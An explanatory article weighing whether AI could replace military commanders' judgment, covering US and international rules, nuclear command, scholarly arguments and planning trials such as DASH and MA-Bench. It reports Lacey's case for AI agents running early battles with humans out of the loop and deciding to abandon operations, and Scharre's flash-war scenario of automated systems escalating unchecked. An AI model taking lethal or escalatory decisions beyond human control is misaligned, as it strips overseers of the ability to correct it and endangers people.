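# Could AI replace human commanders' judgment in military strategy and operational planning?

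## What commanders decide, and what the rules reserve for humans

Military command is the legal authority to direct armed forces and responsibility for what they do. Commanders have always had staffs to help them exercise it, and armed forces now use artificial intelligence (AI) for part of the staff's work: sorting intelligence, drafting plans and ranking targets. Much of the recent interest concerns large language models, AI systems that are trained on text and can answer questions, reason in words and operate other software. People disagree about whether such systems could also take over the commander's role.

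Commanders use judgment to decide what matters, how much risk is acceptable and which action to take. Data about a bridge can help predict that it will probably fall by Thursday, but whether the bridge is worth two hundred casualties is a judgment that no amount of data about it can settle.

People in this debate tend to conflate three questions: whether AI can judge well, whether the speed of war will force commanders to hand decisions over to it, and whether they should. The answers can differ. An army might have good reasons to keep a person in charge even if its AI judges well, or it might hand decisions to an AI that judges badly because the enemy acts too fast for people to decide.

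### Levels of war and the planning process

Strategy is the choice of how to use military force to reach political aims, such as whether to retake a lost province or wear the occupier down until it negotiates. Tactics concerns how units fight particular battles. The operational level lies between the two. There, commanders turn strategic aims into campaigns by deciding which forces to use, where and when to use them, and how to supply them.

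A tactical commander has a specific task, while an operational commander runs several efforts at once, all drawing on the same troops and fuel. Hochfellner (2026), in *Operational Art In The Digital Age*, says this is what makes the operational level difficult. Reinforcing one effort may win a local success while another runs out of strength too early, and waiting saves strength but gives up tempo and initiative. Hochfellner treats balancing these trade-offs as partly a matter of method and partly one of experience, creativity and judgment.

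Staffs plan by a fixed procedure, which has seven steps in the current US Army version. *What about Military Decision-Making?* (D'Alessio, Aitella and colleagues, 2024) traces the procedure back through early twentieth-century US Army doctrine to the Prussian General Staff of the late nineteenth century.

1. The staff receives the mission from higher headquarters. The commander decides how much of the available time to spend on planning; the usual rule is a third, with the rest left to subordinates.
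2. The staff analyses the mission, separating facts from assumptions and working out tasks that the order implies without stating. The commander then restates the mission and gives an intent, meaning the result that matters and why.
3. The staff develops courses of action, each a worked-out option for carrying out the mission. It drops any whose cost would be out of proportion to the gain.
4. Officers test each course in a wargame, a simulated conflict in which some of them play the enemy and look for ways to wreck the plan.
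5. The staff compares the courses against criteria such as speed, casualties and simplicity, often with a numerical weight on each.
6. The commander chooses one, changes one, or sends the staff back to start again.
7. The staff writes and issues the orders.

Judgment enters well before the sixth step, the obvious place for it. According to D'Alessio and colleagues, planning mainly produces a definition of the task and a method for doing it, and the commander settles the definition in step two. Step three matters more than it seems to, because a commander who picks from three options has already accepted somebody's view of what the options are. The weights in step five are judgments written as numbers. Step four is the closest to pure prediction, so it suits a machine best.

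The OODA loop shapes how officers talk about decisions once fighting starts. The US Air Force colonel John Boyd developed this cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting to explain how one side gets the better of another. He emphasized orientation most, the way a person makes sense of what they see. Going through the loop quickly is no advantage if a commander has the wrong picture of the enemy. Many readers nevertheless take the loop as a race that the faster side wins, and on that reading a machine's speed is clearly appealing.

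In mission command, commanders tell subordinates their intent and let them decide how to fulfil it. The practice has Prussian roots, and it depends on subordinates knowing what the commander would want in situations nobody foresaw. Giving an AI system a goal and letting it find the means resembles mission command, but one difference is that a captain who gets it wrong can face a court martial.

### Four degrees of machine involvement

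Suppose a commander holds one armoured brigade in reserve, and the enemy attacks in the north. This may be the main attack, or a feint to draw the brigade away before the main attack comes in the south. The brigade can reach only one sector in time, and if the main attack hits the other sector, that sector will be lost.

A machine can take part in a commander's decision to four degrees. In the first, it provides information. For example, software combines drone video, intercepted radio traffic and reports from the front, and estimates a 59 percent chance that the main attack is in the north. *Horizon Scan of Emerging Issues at the Intersection of National Security* (Hereth, de Boisboissel and colleagues, 2025) uses the same figure, a "59% chance of attack", to ask whether an officer should treat such an output as a coin toss or as certain enough to justify lethal force.

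The forecast alone cannot determine where to send the brigade, because the choice also depends on how bad each loss would be. If losing either sector would be equally bad, the brigade should go north. If losing the south would be twice as bad, because the supply port is there, the brigade should go south. Sending it north would then carry an expected loss of 0.41 × 2 = 0.82, compared with 0.59 × 1 = 0.59 for sending it south. The commander must judge how much worse losing the south would be.

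In the second degree, the machine recommends an action, such as sending the brigade south. To do this, it needs a value for the port, which comes from a programmer, a staff officer or the training data, and which the commander may never see. The commander can still refuse. In the third degree, the machine acts unless stopped, so the movement order goes out in ten minutes if nobody cancels it. In the fourth, it decides alone, and the commander learns that the brigade has left. The first two degrees are decision support, in which software informs or advises a human who still decides. The last two are delegation, in which a machine decides, with or without a human able to stop it.

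The main positions in the debate differ over how far along this scale armed forces can or should go. The scholars Cameron Hunter and Bleddyn Bowen hold that AI cannot make judgments of this kind at all. A second view is that human judgment becomes more valuable as machines make prediction easier, because someone must still decide how much the port matters. A third is that AI should only advise commanders. The fourth is that the need for speed will force commanders to delegate decisions to AI, even if they would prefer not to.

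### The American rules

The best-known rule on human judgment in war is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It requires designers to build autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

The phrase leaves room for interpretation. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) cites a 2018 US government paper that calls "appropriate" a flexible term, whose meaning can vary with the weapon, the kind of war and even the function within one weapon. People need not control the weapon manually, as long as they decide how, when, where and why to use it. The directive therefore permits weapons at or close to each of the last three degrees. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected (a human "in the loop"),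 a supervised one fires unless the operator halts it ("on the loop"), and a fully autonomous one selects and engages targets without further human help ("out of the loop"). These categories are also disputed. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, argues for updating them but keeping the basic scheme.

The directive mostly adds procedural requirements. Senior officials must approve most new autonomous weapons twice, before formal development and before fielding. Some defensive systems are exempt, such as supervised ones that protect a base or ship from incoming missiles. The deputy secretary can waive the review for urgent military need, though Congress must now be told of any waiver.

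For command, the more important clause is the one that excludes autonomous systems "that are not weapon systems" from the directive. The exclusion covers software that drafts a campaign plan and, on a plain reading, software that orders the reserve brigade south without human approval, even though that order could lead to far more deaths than a single missile. The department's 2020 AI principles do cover planning tools. They require personnel to "exercise appropriate levels of judgment and care" and to remain responsible for how they use AI, but this is a general duty without the directive's review process.

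Policy in 2026 has pushed towards faster adoption. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued a new AI strategy on January 9. One of its projects, Agent Network, is to develop AI agents for battle management and decision support, from campaign planning to strikes. Hegseth also told the department to require vendors to accept "any lawful use" of their models, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). When the AI company Anthropic refused contract changes that would have removed its safeguards against use in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance, the Pentagon took coercive measures against it.

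On June 5 President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which orders agencies to adopt AI faster and remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". It requires the systems to be reliable and controllable and to respect the chain of command, which it defines as a succession of "individuals". The phrase "human judgment" does not appear in the memorandum. It makes commanders accountable in a passage about free speech, ideological bias, surveillance and privacy, which does not mention the choice to use force.

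The same memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days, until early September, to update Directive 3000.09. A week after the signing, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Hegseth to raise concerns about a hurried revision and ask what would offset the risks if the new version cut testing or limited human judgment over the use of force. It is unclear whether the department met the deadline. No revised text seems to have come out by early December, which would leave the January 2023 version in force.

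Congress may address some of this in statute. In June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defense bill that would turn "appropriate levels of human judgment" from policy into law and spell out more of what it requires. The Arms Control Association reports that operators would have to be able to supervise a system, intervene and take manual control, and that the system would have to record how it selected targets. These requirements describe a weapon, and it is hard to see what manual control would mean for a planning assistant. The bill was still a draft in mid-October, when *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compared the version passed by the full House with the committee's.

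Hegseth's proposed Autonomous Warfare Command would bring scattered drone programmes under one four-star officer; it would not give command to machines. It would be the military's twelfth combatant command, according to *Hegseth plans 'Autonomous Warfare Command'* (Peniston, 2026), published after Hegseth announced the plan on September 30. Congress must authorize it. An internal memo of November 30, obtained by Vincent (2026) for *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, sets deadlines of January 7, 2027 for naming a commander and October 1, 2027 for a first working capability.

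The Pentagon has few people to oversee its use of AI. In October the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the Pentagon's responsible-AI division had filled three of its ten authorized posts as of February 2026. Oliverio (2026), in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*, adds that 29 of the 64 tasks in the department's responsible-AI plan were incomplete in April, and that its responsible-AI working council did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. This understaffing matters more for planning software than for missiles, because planning software has no equivalent of the senior weapons review.

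### International declarations

Other governments use different terms. According to The Cove, the Australian Army's professional journal, Britain asks for "appropriate human oversight", NATO asks for "appropriate levels of judgment and care", and a group of 42 states asked for "meaningful human control" in a joint statement in September 2025. Meaningful human control is the most demanding of the three, since a person can exercise judgment at the start of an operation and have no control an hour later.

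The broadest American-led text is the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy of November 2023. It covers military AI in general, including decision support, and calls for AI to be used within a responsible human chain of command. By November 2024, 58 states had endorsed it, according to the Congressional Research Service, but China and Russia had not.

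A parallel series of summits, called REAIM (Responsible AI in the Military Domain), has lost support over time. At The Hague in 2023, the United States and China both backed the call to action, under which humans remain responsible for decisions made with AI. At Seoul in 2024, China declined the more detailed text, which mentions human judgment and control over the use of force. At A Coruña in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed, and neither the United States nor China did.

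The UN General Assembly passed a resolution on military AI in December 2024, with only Russia and North Korea voting against. It affirms that international law applies to these systems and invites states to give their views. None of these texts is binding, and none provides for inspection or penalties. Their effect depends on whether governments copy the wording into orders to their own forces.

### Nuclear command

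The decision to use nuclear weapons is the only one that the great powers have specifically reserved for people. In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over that decision, but their statement included no way to verify compliance.

An older American rule, in the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, went further by promising a human in the loop for "all actions critical to informing and executing" a president's decision. The word "informing" extends the rule to the warning the president receives, as well as the order the president gives. The Biden administration repeated the rule in guidance attached to its 2024 memorandum on AI and national security. NSPM-11 rescinded that memorandum "and associated guidance", so the guidance's version of the rule appears to have lapsed, although a classified annex may restate it.

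Using AI to warn of a nuclear attack is a separate question from using it to decide on a launch, and the arguments are not equally strong. Early-warning crews must decide within minutes whether satellites and radars are showing an attack. AI that compares many sensors at once could catch a false alarm sooner and give a president more time to think. But there has never been a nuclear missile attack for a system to learn from, and an enemy could try to deceive the software. Crews may also fall into automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence should raise doubt. In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported five incoming American missiles. The officer Stanislav Petrov judged the report a malfunction, partly because he thought a real first strike would involve many more missiles, but he might have found a more convincing system harder to doubt.

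The case for AI in the launch decision rests on deterrence. If a first strike could kill a country's leaders before they gave an order, a system that retaliated without them would remove the reason to try. The Soviet Union built Perimeter, a partly automatic system, on this logic and kept human officers in it. But a country with missile submarines at sea can already retaliate after a first strike, so automation would add little deterrence, and a false alarm could start a war with nobody in a position to question it.

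The Senate committee's draft follows this line, at least partly. It would forbid using AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon", but that wording does not cover early warning or choosing targets for nuclear weapons. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed a separate ban on using AI to choose those targets on June 2, but the committee left it out, according to the Arms Control Association.

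## Arguments over whether a machine can judge and whether speed will force delegation

### Hunter and Bowen's argument

Hunter and Bowen (2023), in *We'll Never Have a Model of an AI Major-General*, argue that AI cannot command because commanders rely on one kind of reasoning and machine learning on another. In their view no amount of extra data or computing power would help, and this holds for tactics as well as strategy. The argument has four steps:

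1. War is unbounded. Chess and Go have fixed rules, a fixed board and an agreed way to win. In war the enemy can do something nobody had thought of as a move, and politics decides what counts as winning.
2. Machine learning works by induction, which infers a general pattern, or the next case, from past cases.
3. Command requires abduction, which infers the explanation that would best account for incomplete or surprising facts.
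4. Induction cannot do the work of abduction, so nobody can improve an inductive machine into a commander.

Floridi, Morley and colleagues (2025), in *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?*, explain abduction with an example. Someone comes home to a wet lawn and concludes that it rained, inferring a cause from its effect. They may be wrong, because a sprinkler could also have wet the lawn.

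Suppose the staff of the commander with one armoured brigade in reserve estimates a 70 percent chance that the main attack is in the north. Scouts then report that the enemy guns there have hardly any shells stacked behind them. The commander may infer that the northern attack is a feint, because that would explain the missing shells. Hunter and Bowen link this kind of inference to Carl von Clausewitz, the nineteenth-century Prussian theorist of war. The obvious counterpart in his work is *coup d'œil*, a commander's ability to see quickly what others would see only after long study, if at all.

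The argument that war differs from board games is well supported. According to War on the Rocks, AlphaZero reached superhuman strength at chess and Go within hours. It could do so because it played against itself and the rules scored every game. Nobody can replay a war a million times, and no rulebook scores the result. AI systems can also fail when an opponent does something odd. Military Strategy Magazine recounts how an amateur beat a leading Go program by building a large loop of stones while distracting it in a corner. US marines got past a system for detecting human movement by turning somersaults and hiding under cardboard boxes.

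Hunter and Bowen call undecidability the biggest hurdle for AI in command. A question is undecidable if no procedure can answer every instance of it correctly. In 1936, for example, Alan Turing proved that no program can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. Hunter and Bowen cite a proof about the card game Magic: The Gathering. *Magic: The Gathering is Turing Complete* (Churchill et al., 2019) shows how to lay out the cards so that the rules force every remaining move and the moves carry out a computer program. Thomas Bläsius, in lecture slides on the proof, links this to Turing's result by noting that the first player wins if and only if the program stops. No method can therefore work out the winner of every such game. If calculation cannot always determine the winner of a card game, it seems unlikely to do so for a war.

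Once the cards are in the layout used in the proof, neither player has any choices left, so the result has no bearing on who plays better. People cannot work out the winner of every such game either. Good play also does not require a complete solution. Nobody has solved chess, yet programs have beaten the best human players since the 1990s. A general needs to choose better than the enemy, and undecidability does not stop a machine from doing that any more than it stops a person.

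### Does inductive training rule out abduction?

Hunter and Bowen's argument is weakest where it moves from how a system learns to what it can infer afterwards. Human commanders learn from past cases too. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat (2026), in *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement*, stress that *coup d'œil* grows through education, experience and repeated practice, though Clausewitz also allowed for some inborn talent. If experience can teach a general to make abductive inferences, Hunter and Bowen need a further reason why training could not teach a machine to do the same.

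Computers can already do part of the work by using Bayes' theorem to compare explanations. The theorem multiplies how likely each explanation was beforehand by how likely it makes the new evidence. Suppose the chance that the main attack is in the north starts at 70 percent, and that a real attack would leave so few shells behind the guns one time in ten and a feint six times in ten. The real attack scores 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07 and the feint 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18, so the chance that the main attack is in the north falls to 0.07 / (0.07 + 0.18), or 28 percent.

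However, the formula does not supply the possible explanations, such as that the enemy has run out of shells or hidden them in a wood. Thinking of an explanation that nobody has listed is harder than comparing those already listed, and Hunter and Bowen's claim would have to hold for this harder task.

Floridi and colleagues think language models only appear to infer explanations. A model learns from text in which people explain things, so it produces text that looks like an explanation, without understanding it or checking it against the world. They concede that models often come up with plausible hypotheses and choose among listed explanations nearly as well as people do. In one study they cite, investigators found some of a GPT-based assistant's theories about a crime new and worth exploring.

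They also describe two faults that would be dangerous in war. Models tend to favour the most familiar explanation, so a feint that fits a familiar pattern could mislead them. Models also tend to offer an explanation even when they should respond that the answer is unknown.

It matters less whether a model's reasoning counts as "abduction" than whether its explanations are right, at least where people can test them. If a machine regularly found the right explanation, a commander would have good reason to listen to it. But commanders often have to act before they can test an explanation, and then they have to trust the process that produced it.

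A recent result in theoretical computer science illustrates both points. In October 2026 OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that a logic problem called 3-SAT takes exponential time to solve, and the refutation came with a machine-checked proof (Lance Fortnow, *The Exponential Time Refutation*, 2026). Many researchers had built on the hypothesis, so a system that could only repeat common patterns in its training text would have been unlikely to overturn it. Inductive training evidently does not confine a system to familiar conclusions. But a proof checker can reject many bad proofs before anyone relies on a good one, and a commander has no such check. To test a theory about missing shells, he can only send more scouts, and the enemy may have planted false evidence for them to find.

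It is also unclear which systems the argument covers. Hunter and Bowen wrote about "narrow AI" and regarded general AI as science fiction, with no known research programme that could lead to it. If "narrow" means built for one task, the term fits a Go program much better than a current language model, which can summarise intelligence, write software and draft a plan. If it means any system that learns from data, it covers language models too, but then the argument depends on the doubtful step from inductive training to inductive reasoning. A related argument, published in *Military Strategy Magazine* in 2023 and based on work by the computer scientist Mark Bishop, is that computation never amounts to understanding, so AI will never carry knowledge from one field to another. That prediction now looks wrong, though AI does still make occasional absurd mistakes, as Bishop also predicted.

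There seem to be few direct published replies to Hunter and Bowen. Shaheer Ahmad (2026), in *How the Nature of Warfare Affects the AI Optimism*, restates their argument and adds the example of the 2025 crisis between India and Pakistan, in which both sides departed from their established rules of engagement. The example shows that past crises can be a poor guide, but not that human commanders saw the change coming. On the other side, Gerras and Hill argued in 2024 that military AI would surpass even the most experienced commanders. Hill and Blair, writing in *War on the Rocks* in 2025, point to AlphaZero and expect the best machine strategies to be hard for commanders to understand, though evidence from Go will not persuade anyone who thinks war is unlike the game.

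Hunter and Bowen's argument about evidence is more convincing than their argument about logic. Wars are few and differ from one another, and the enemy plants false clues. These are good reasons to expect machines to be unreliable commanders, but they don't show that machines will never be reliable, and the same problems make command difficult for human generals.

### Prediction and judgment

Goldfarb and Lindsay (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence in War*, also expect people to keep command, but for an economic reason. They divide a decision into four parts:

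- Data is the information that comes in about the world.
- Prediction fills in what is missing, including facts about the present, such as where the enemy's main force is.
- Judgment sets the value of each possible outcome.
- Action carries out the choice.

AI makes predictions easier to produce. Goldfarb and Lindsay expect this to raise the demand for human judgment, because prediction and judgment are used together.

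Much of what Hunter and Bowen call abduction counts as prediction under this scheme, because spotting a feint means filling in missing information. Goldfarb and Lindsay could therefore still want a person to decide how much losing the port would matter, even if they accepted that a machine might spot the feint.

They expect the usefulness of AI to depend on how much good data there is and how clearly someone can define the judgment, which gives four cases:

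| | Plentiful data | Sparse data |
|---|---|---|
| Clear judgment | Machines do well (logistics, administration) | Automation is risky (targeting errors) |
| Difficult judgment | People and machines work together (intelligence, planning) | People do better (strategy, command) |

A weapon with a clear goal but poor data may fire on civilians or friendly troops. Even with plenty of data, a planning staff needs people to notice when the mission has changed and the data no longer fits it.

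The brigade shows how prediction and judgment separate. Go back to the forecast before the report about the shells, with a probability of 0.7 for the north and 0.3 for the south. The commander can commit the reserve to the north or hold it. Holding it is worth 0. Committing it is worth +10 if the attack comes in the north and −30 if it comes in the south. The expected value of committing is

0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × (−30) = 7 − 9 = −2,

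so the commander should hold. If the commander values the loss at −20 instead, the result is 7 − 6 = +1, and the brigade should go. The prediction has not changed.

The same arithmetic suggests a limit to Goldfarb and Lindsay's claim. If the forecast for the north rose to 0.95, the commander should commit unless the loss was worse than −190. Very good prediction can therefore leave less for the commander to judge, at least once somebody has listed the options. Goldfarb and Lindsay would answer that forecasts in war are rarely that good, and that an enemy facing a good prediction machine will try to change the problem.

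A machine might learn the values too. Suppose a general holds the reserve when the forecast chance of success is 0.7 but commits it at 0.8. If success is worth +10 and holding is worth 0, the general must value failure at between about −23 and −40, and observing more choices would narrow the range. But past choices include mistakes, which the machine would learn as if they were preferences. Values also change. A port, for example, may matter much more on the day peace talks open.

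Language models already weigh factors such as domestic support and civilian casualties in some way, even if no one intended them to. *The Prompt War* (2025) describes an experiment in which a model decides whether to launch a military intervention. The scenarios vary seven factors, including these two, and the model answers each scenario 100 times because its answers are not fully consistent. Experiments like this can measure how a model trades one factor against another, but not whether the trade is right. Even if a machine could predict exactly what a commander would choose, a government might still want a person to be accountable for the choice.

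### Speed

In their 2017 essay *On Hyperwar*, John Allen, a retired US Marine general, and Amir Husain, a technology entrepreneur, described wars too fast for people to direct. In hyperwar, machines go through the OODA loop almost instantly and with almost no human decisions, so a side that waited for people to decide would always be late.

Chinese military writers have made similar predictions. The People's Liberation Army (PLA) expects war to become "intelligentized", and the PLA theorist Chen Hanghui has written of a "singularity" on the battlefield, after which human minds can no longer keep up. In June 2024 the *South China Morning Post* reported that researchers at a PLA college had built an "AI commander" to take the top role in computer wargames when senior officers were unavailable. It had no authority over real forces, so the article is better evidence that China wants AI to test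 plans than that it intends to let AI command.

In Small Wars Journal's *Humanity's Last Order*, James Lacey (2026), a professor at the Marine Corps War College, goes further. He expects AI to control the decisive early battles of conflicts after 2030, and any military that keeps people in or on the loop to lose. His prediction assumes artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that does every cognitive task at least as well as people, or a version specialised for war. Before the war, officers and AI would write a commander's intent of perhaps tens of thousands of pages, which software agents would then pursue at every level. If a swarm of 10,000 drones lost 1,000 on its first target, for example, an agent could reassign the rest. The intent would be the last order a person gave the system, so it would have to include any moral limits.

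Some of the decisions Lacey gives to machines have little to do with speed. If losses in the Taiwan Strait were very heavy, AI agents might abandon operations there and seek better opportunities elsewhere. That could be the most important political decision of the war, and nobody would need to make it in microseconds. The huge statement of intent is also an attempt to settle every judgment in advance. Goldfarb and Lindsay think this works only when people can specify beforehand exactly when to take each action. Lacey accepts that such systems may collapse in situations outside their training data.

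Lacey would leave the decision to start a war to people, because false alarms have nearly caused nuclear wars. But military systems could defend themselves without permission once the enemy attacked. A machine would then have to decide whether an attack had begun, as Petrov did in 1983.

Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who worked on the Pentagon's autonomous weapons policy, warns in *Army of None* (2018) that speed could lead to a "flash war", in which interacting algorithms escalate a conflict before people can step in. He compares this to the "flash crash" of May 2010, when automated trading helped drive US share prices down by nearly a tenth before they largely recovered the same day. In a military version, one side's drone might stray across a border, the other side's defences might shoot it down, and the first side's software might treat the shot as an attack and return fire. Nobody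 could halt two hostile armies the way a stock exchange can suspend trading. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) cites Scharre's warning alongside James Johnson's concern that shorter decision times and opaque machine reasoning could undermine the signalling on which nuclear stability depends.

Hyperwar and flash war both rest on the premise that machines will act faster than people can follow. Opposing militaries might both be safer if they kept people involved, but neither would want to be the only one to do so.

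Fast engagements do not necessarily require fast strategy. Automation makes sense for a crew under missile attack, which may have only seconds to respond. An armoured brigade takes hours to move, so deciding ten minutes sooner gains much less. A government may have weeks to decide whether to widen a war or negotiate. The Center for Strategic and International Studies notes that some critics see little use for the OODA (observe, orient, decide, act) loop in managing insurgencies or nuclear brinkmanship.

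In the war on Iran, according to Lacey, AI made it possible to plan and carry out more than 13,000 strikes in 38 days, or about 340 a day. Arquilla (2026), in *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling*, judges that the air campaign still failed strategically. If he is right, faster targeting did not make up for the lack of a workable strategy, though one war cannot show that slower planning would have worked better. Goldfarb and Lindsay think AI could make wars longer, because an enemy that cannot win a fast war has reason to avoid one and attack alliances and public support instead.

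Machines that act quickly at the tactical level can still limit people's later decisions. Blair Wilcox and Chase Metcalf of the US Army War College, who have run many wargames, warn in War Room's *Human Agency in the Age of Autonomous Systems* against letting machines rush people into tactically efficient decisions that are strategically disastrous. A president might keep full authority over war aims but learn at the first crisis meeting that the two sides' automated defences had already been firing at each other for four minutes.

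## Tests of AI as planner and decision-maker

### Military planning trials

In 2025 the US Air Force ran three planning trials called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming). Software developers had about two weeks to build AI tools, and the Air Force compared planning with the tools to planning without them.

In the second trial, DASH-2, human staff and AI tools planned ways to strike a set of targets with the aircraft and weapons available. The staff produced three courses of action in about 16 minutes, while the AI tools produced ten in about eight seconds, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025). Some of the AI plans would not have worked. A general on the project called the errors subtle, such as failing to allow for the right kind of sensor in certain weather, which makes them harder to catch than absurd ones.

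The Air Force's own account is more favourable. Henley's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy* reports that the software's accuracy was "on par with human performance" and that one change to an algorithm would have raised its valid recommendations from 70 percent to more than 90. Both accounts can be right if the human plans also had faults. Two vendors each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or roughly 300 per problem. At 70 percent validity, about 90 solutions per problem would be flawed, and no staff could check them all within that hour.

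In September 2025, DASH-3 set more varied problems, such as moving aircraft after damage to their base or protecting a disabled navy ship. The best AI system took less than a minute, and the Air Force judged 97 percent of its options viable and tactically valid. People took about 19 minutes, and 48 percent of their options met the same standard (Henley, 2026, *Human-machine teaming in battle management*).

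The comparison favoured the machine in several ways. The Air Force scored a trial of its own programme, and neither Henley nor Breaking Defense mentions graders who did not know which options came from a machine. The company behind the best system had cleaned the data and put the briefing into a form its software could read. The human participants had about 20 pages of new material and an hour to solve problems that the organisers had deliberately chosen from outside their normal training. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the project, volunteered many of these caveats in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*, and said that none of the tools was ready for operational use. But people in war often face unfamiliar problems with too much to read, so a machine that copes well with both would be useful.

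The Air Force also compared the best of several AI systems with the human teams as a group, which inflates the AI score. If seven tools each had a true success rate of 80 percent and graders checked 30 options from each, the best would typically score about 90 percent by luck alone. Luck on that scale cannot explain the gap between 48 and 97, but a typical tool might have beaten the humans by much less.

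The tasks in DASH-3 were tactical, and the briefing already included the commander's intent, so they did not test whether a machine could decide an operation's purpose. Generating options is also only one of 13 steps in the Air Force's model for reaching an executable plan.

The Army has released less evidence. In July 2026 the Army Research Laboratory took an experimental planner called COA-GPT to a large exercise at Fort Irwin, California. Soldiers can draw on a shared map to show the software what they want, and it generates options for them to compare. The laboratory aims to cut planning from days or hours to seconds, but its *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning* (2026) gives no measured result. *AGAMOTTO* (Corbett, 2026) describes another Army tool, still in early experiments, that would let commanders explore tactical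 options during a live operation.

### What Scale and Palantir promise

Scale AI is developing a planning system for a higher level of war. In March 2025 the Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the US military, awarded it a prototype contract for the system, Thunderforge, which is intended for the commands responsible for the Indo-Pacific and Europe. DefenseScoop (2025) reported that Thunderforge would combine Scale's AI agents with Anduril's software and Microsoft's language models. The agents criticise a war plan from several angles and look for weaknesses planners have missed. Indo-Pacific Command tried some of these functions in a tabletop exercise that June, according to beSpacific's *Thunderforge Brings AI Agents to Wargames*.

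Scale AI's *The Agentic Revolution in War* (2026) promises that agents will run up to hundreds of thousands of variations of a plan through military simulators, so that staffs can check courses of action in hours or days instead of weeks or months. Later, agents would revise plans continuously as sensor data came in. Scale concedes that continuous revision is "not yet a capability", that the standard measures of AI reliability are immature, and that agents "won't replace the art of command".

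The main measured claim is that planning teams with AI agents finished mission analysis 36 percent faster. *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a Breaking Defense item promoting a Scale eBook, attributes the figure to independent testing by "a leading defense research organization" and adds that the teams' work was at least as good as that of control groups. The result is hard to weigh because the summary does not name the organization, say how many teams took part, or explain how quality was judged.

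Scale AI's *Test More Courses of Action (COAs) and Plan 36% Faster*, an advertisement for the eBook, stretches the claim from mission analysis to "strategic and operational planning time". Mission analysis is only one step of planning. If it takes a third of the total time, cutting it by 36 percent saves 12 percent overall.

Palantir, another large supplier of military software, showed its version of the idea in a 2023 sales video. An operator asked a chatbot for ways to attack enemy equipment, then sent the options up to a commander. The video included no measurements of performance.

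A small trial at the US Army Command and General Staff College compared the usual method of mission analysis with AI agents built on a Palantir platform. Fourteen students using the usual method took about five hours, or roughly 70 person-hours. Two others built the agents and finished in two hours, including an hour of setup, for a total of four person-hours. The agents wrote clearer problem and mission statements than the students did, but they could not draw maps, and they left out risk assessments because of gaps in their instructions.

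Small Wars Journal's *Enhancing Mission Analysis* (2026) rates the AI briefing as 60 percent equivalent to the students' briefing, or 90 percent when slides that depend on graphics are excluded. It does not state who did the rating. On this scale, 100 percent means an exact match with the students' work, so an AI briefing that improved on theirs would score lower.

### Mission analysis without a human staff

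Mission analysis, the planning step that defines the task, takes judgment as well as careful reading. *MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026), by a team mostly from Scale, tested how well language models do it alone. It gave 20 models ten fictional crises, each described in ten to twelve documents with gaps and contradictions. Experts wrote 1,257 pass-or-fail items covering what a sound analysis should contain and mistakes it should avoid. The best model, Muse Spark 1.3, passed 62 percent of them.

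The models did worse the more they had to infer. They met 58 percent of the requirements that a single document stated outright, 49 percent of those that needed facts from several documents, and 33 percent of those that no document stated. In one crisis scenario, US forces protect Cuban civilians while also preparing plans for regime change. A brief by Claude Opus 5 listed the Cuban regime's weaknesses and called for releasing evidence of the regime's killings. It never explained how protecting civilians would weaken the regime's hold on power, although the model had every fact it needed to do so.

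About six in ten of the models' failures to meet a requirement were omissions. The models scored lowest, at 31 percent, on identifying what the commander would need to know before later decisions. Raising a model's reasoning effort made no consistent difference.

MA-Bench partly tests whether models recognise legal limits, because its packets include legal annexes. The models did best, at 72 percent, on constraints (what a force must do) and restraints (what it must not do), though these come from orders and politics as well as law. Keeping to a limit is harder than listing it, and the test did not check whether models would do so while losing a battle.

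It is hard to know how good 62 percent is, because no human staff wrote a brief for comparison. Expert planners also disagreed about what should pass, with four who graded the same 190 items splitting two to two on 26 of them. The 62 percent result is compatible with Scale's claim about speed, since a model that leaves things out can still save time for a staff that notices the gaps.

Wilcox and Metcalf (2026), in *AI Command and Staff*, agree with Hunter and Bowen that AI cannot perform abduction, and offer as evidence an exercise at the US Army War College on July 1, 2025. Student Army strategists had to propose a US response to a Chinese cyberattack, with help from Donovan, a Scale system running OpenAI's GPT-4o. The students never brought up Taiwan, and the AI never prompted them to. Wilcox and Metcalf argue that the AI could not connect the cyberattack to Taiwan because neither the scenario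 nor the students' papers mentioned it.

The exercise is weak evidence that AI is incapable of abduction, and Wilcox and Metcalf themselves call their evidence anecdotal. The students missed Taiwan too, which does not show that people are incapable of abduction. A great deal of published writing links Chinese hostility towards the United States with Taiwan, so even a system that only repeated familiar patterns should have been quite likely to mention it. The AI may have kept to the subjects that the students gave it. GPT-4o was also a fairly old model, without the extended reasoning of later ones.

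MA-Bench is better evidence that models are weak at this kind of inference, because it covers newer models and hundreds of cases. But the models passed a third of the inferred items, so they do not seem completely unable to do it.

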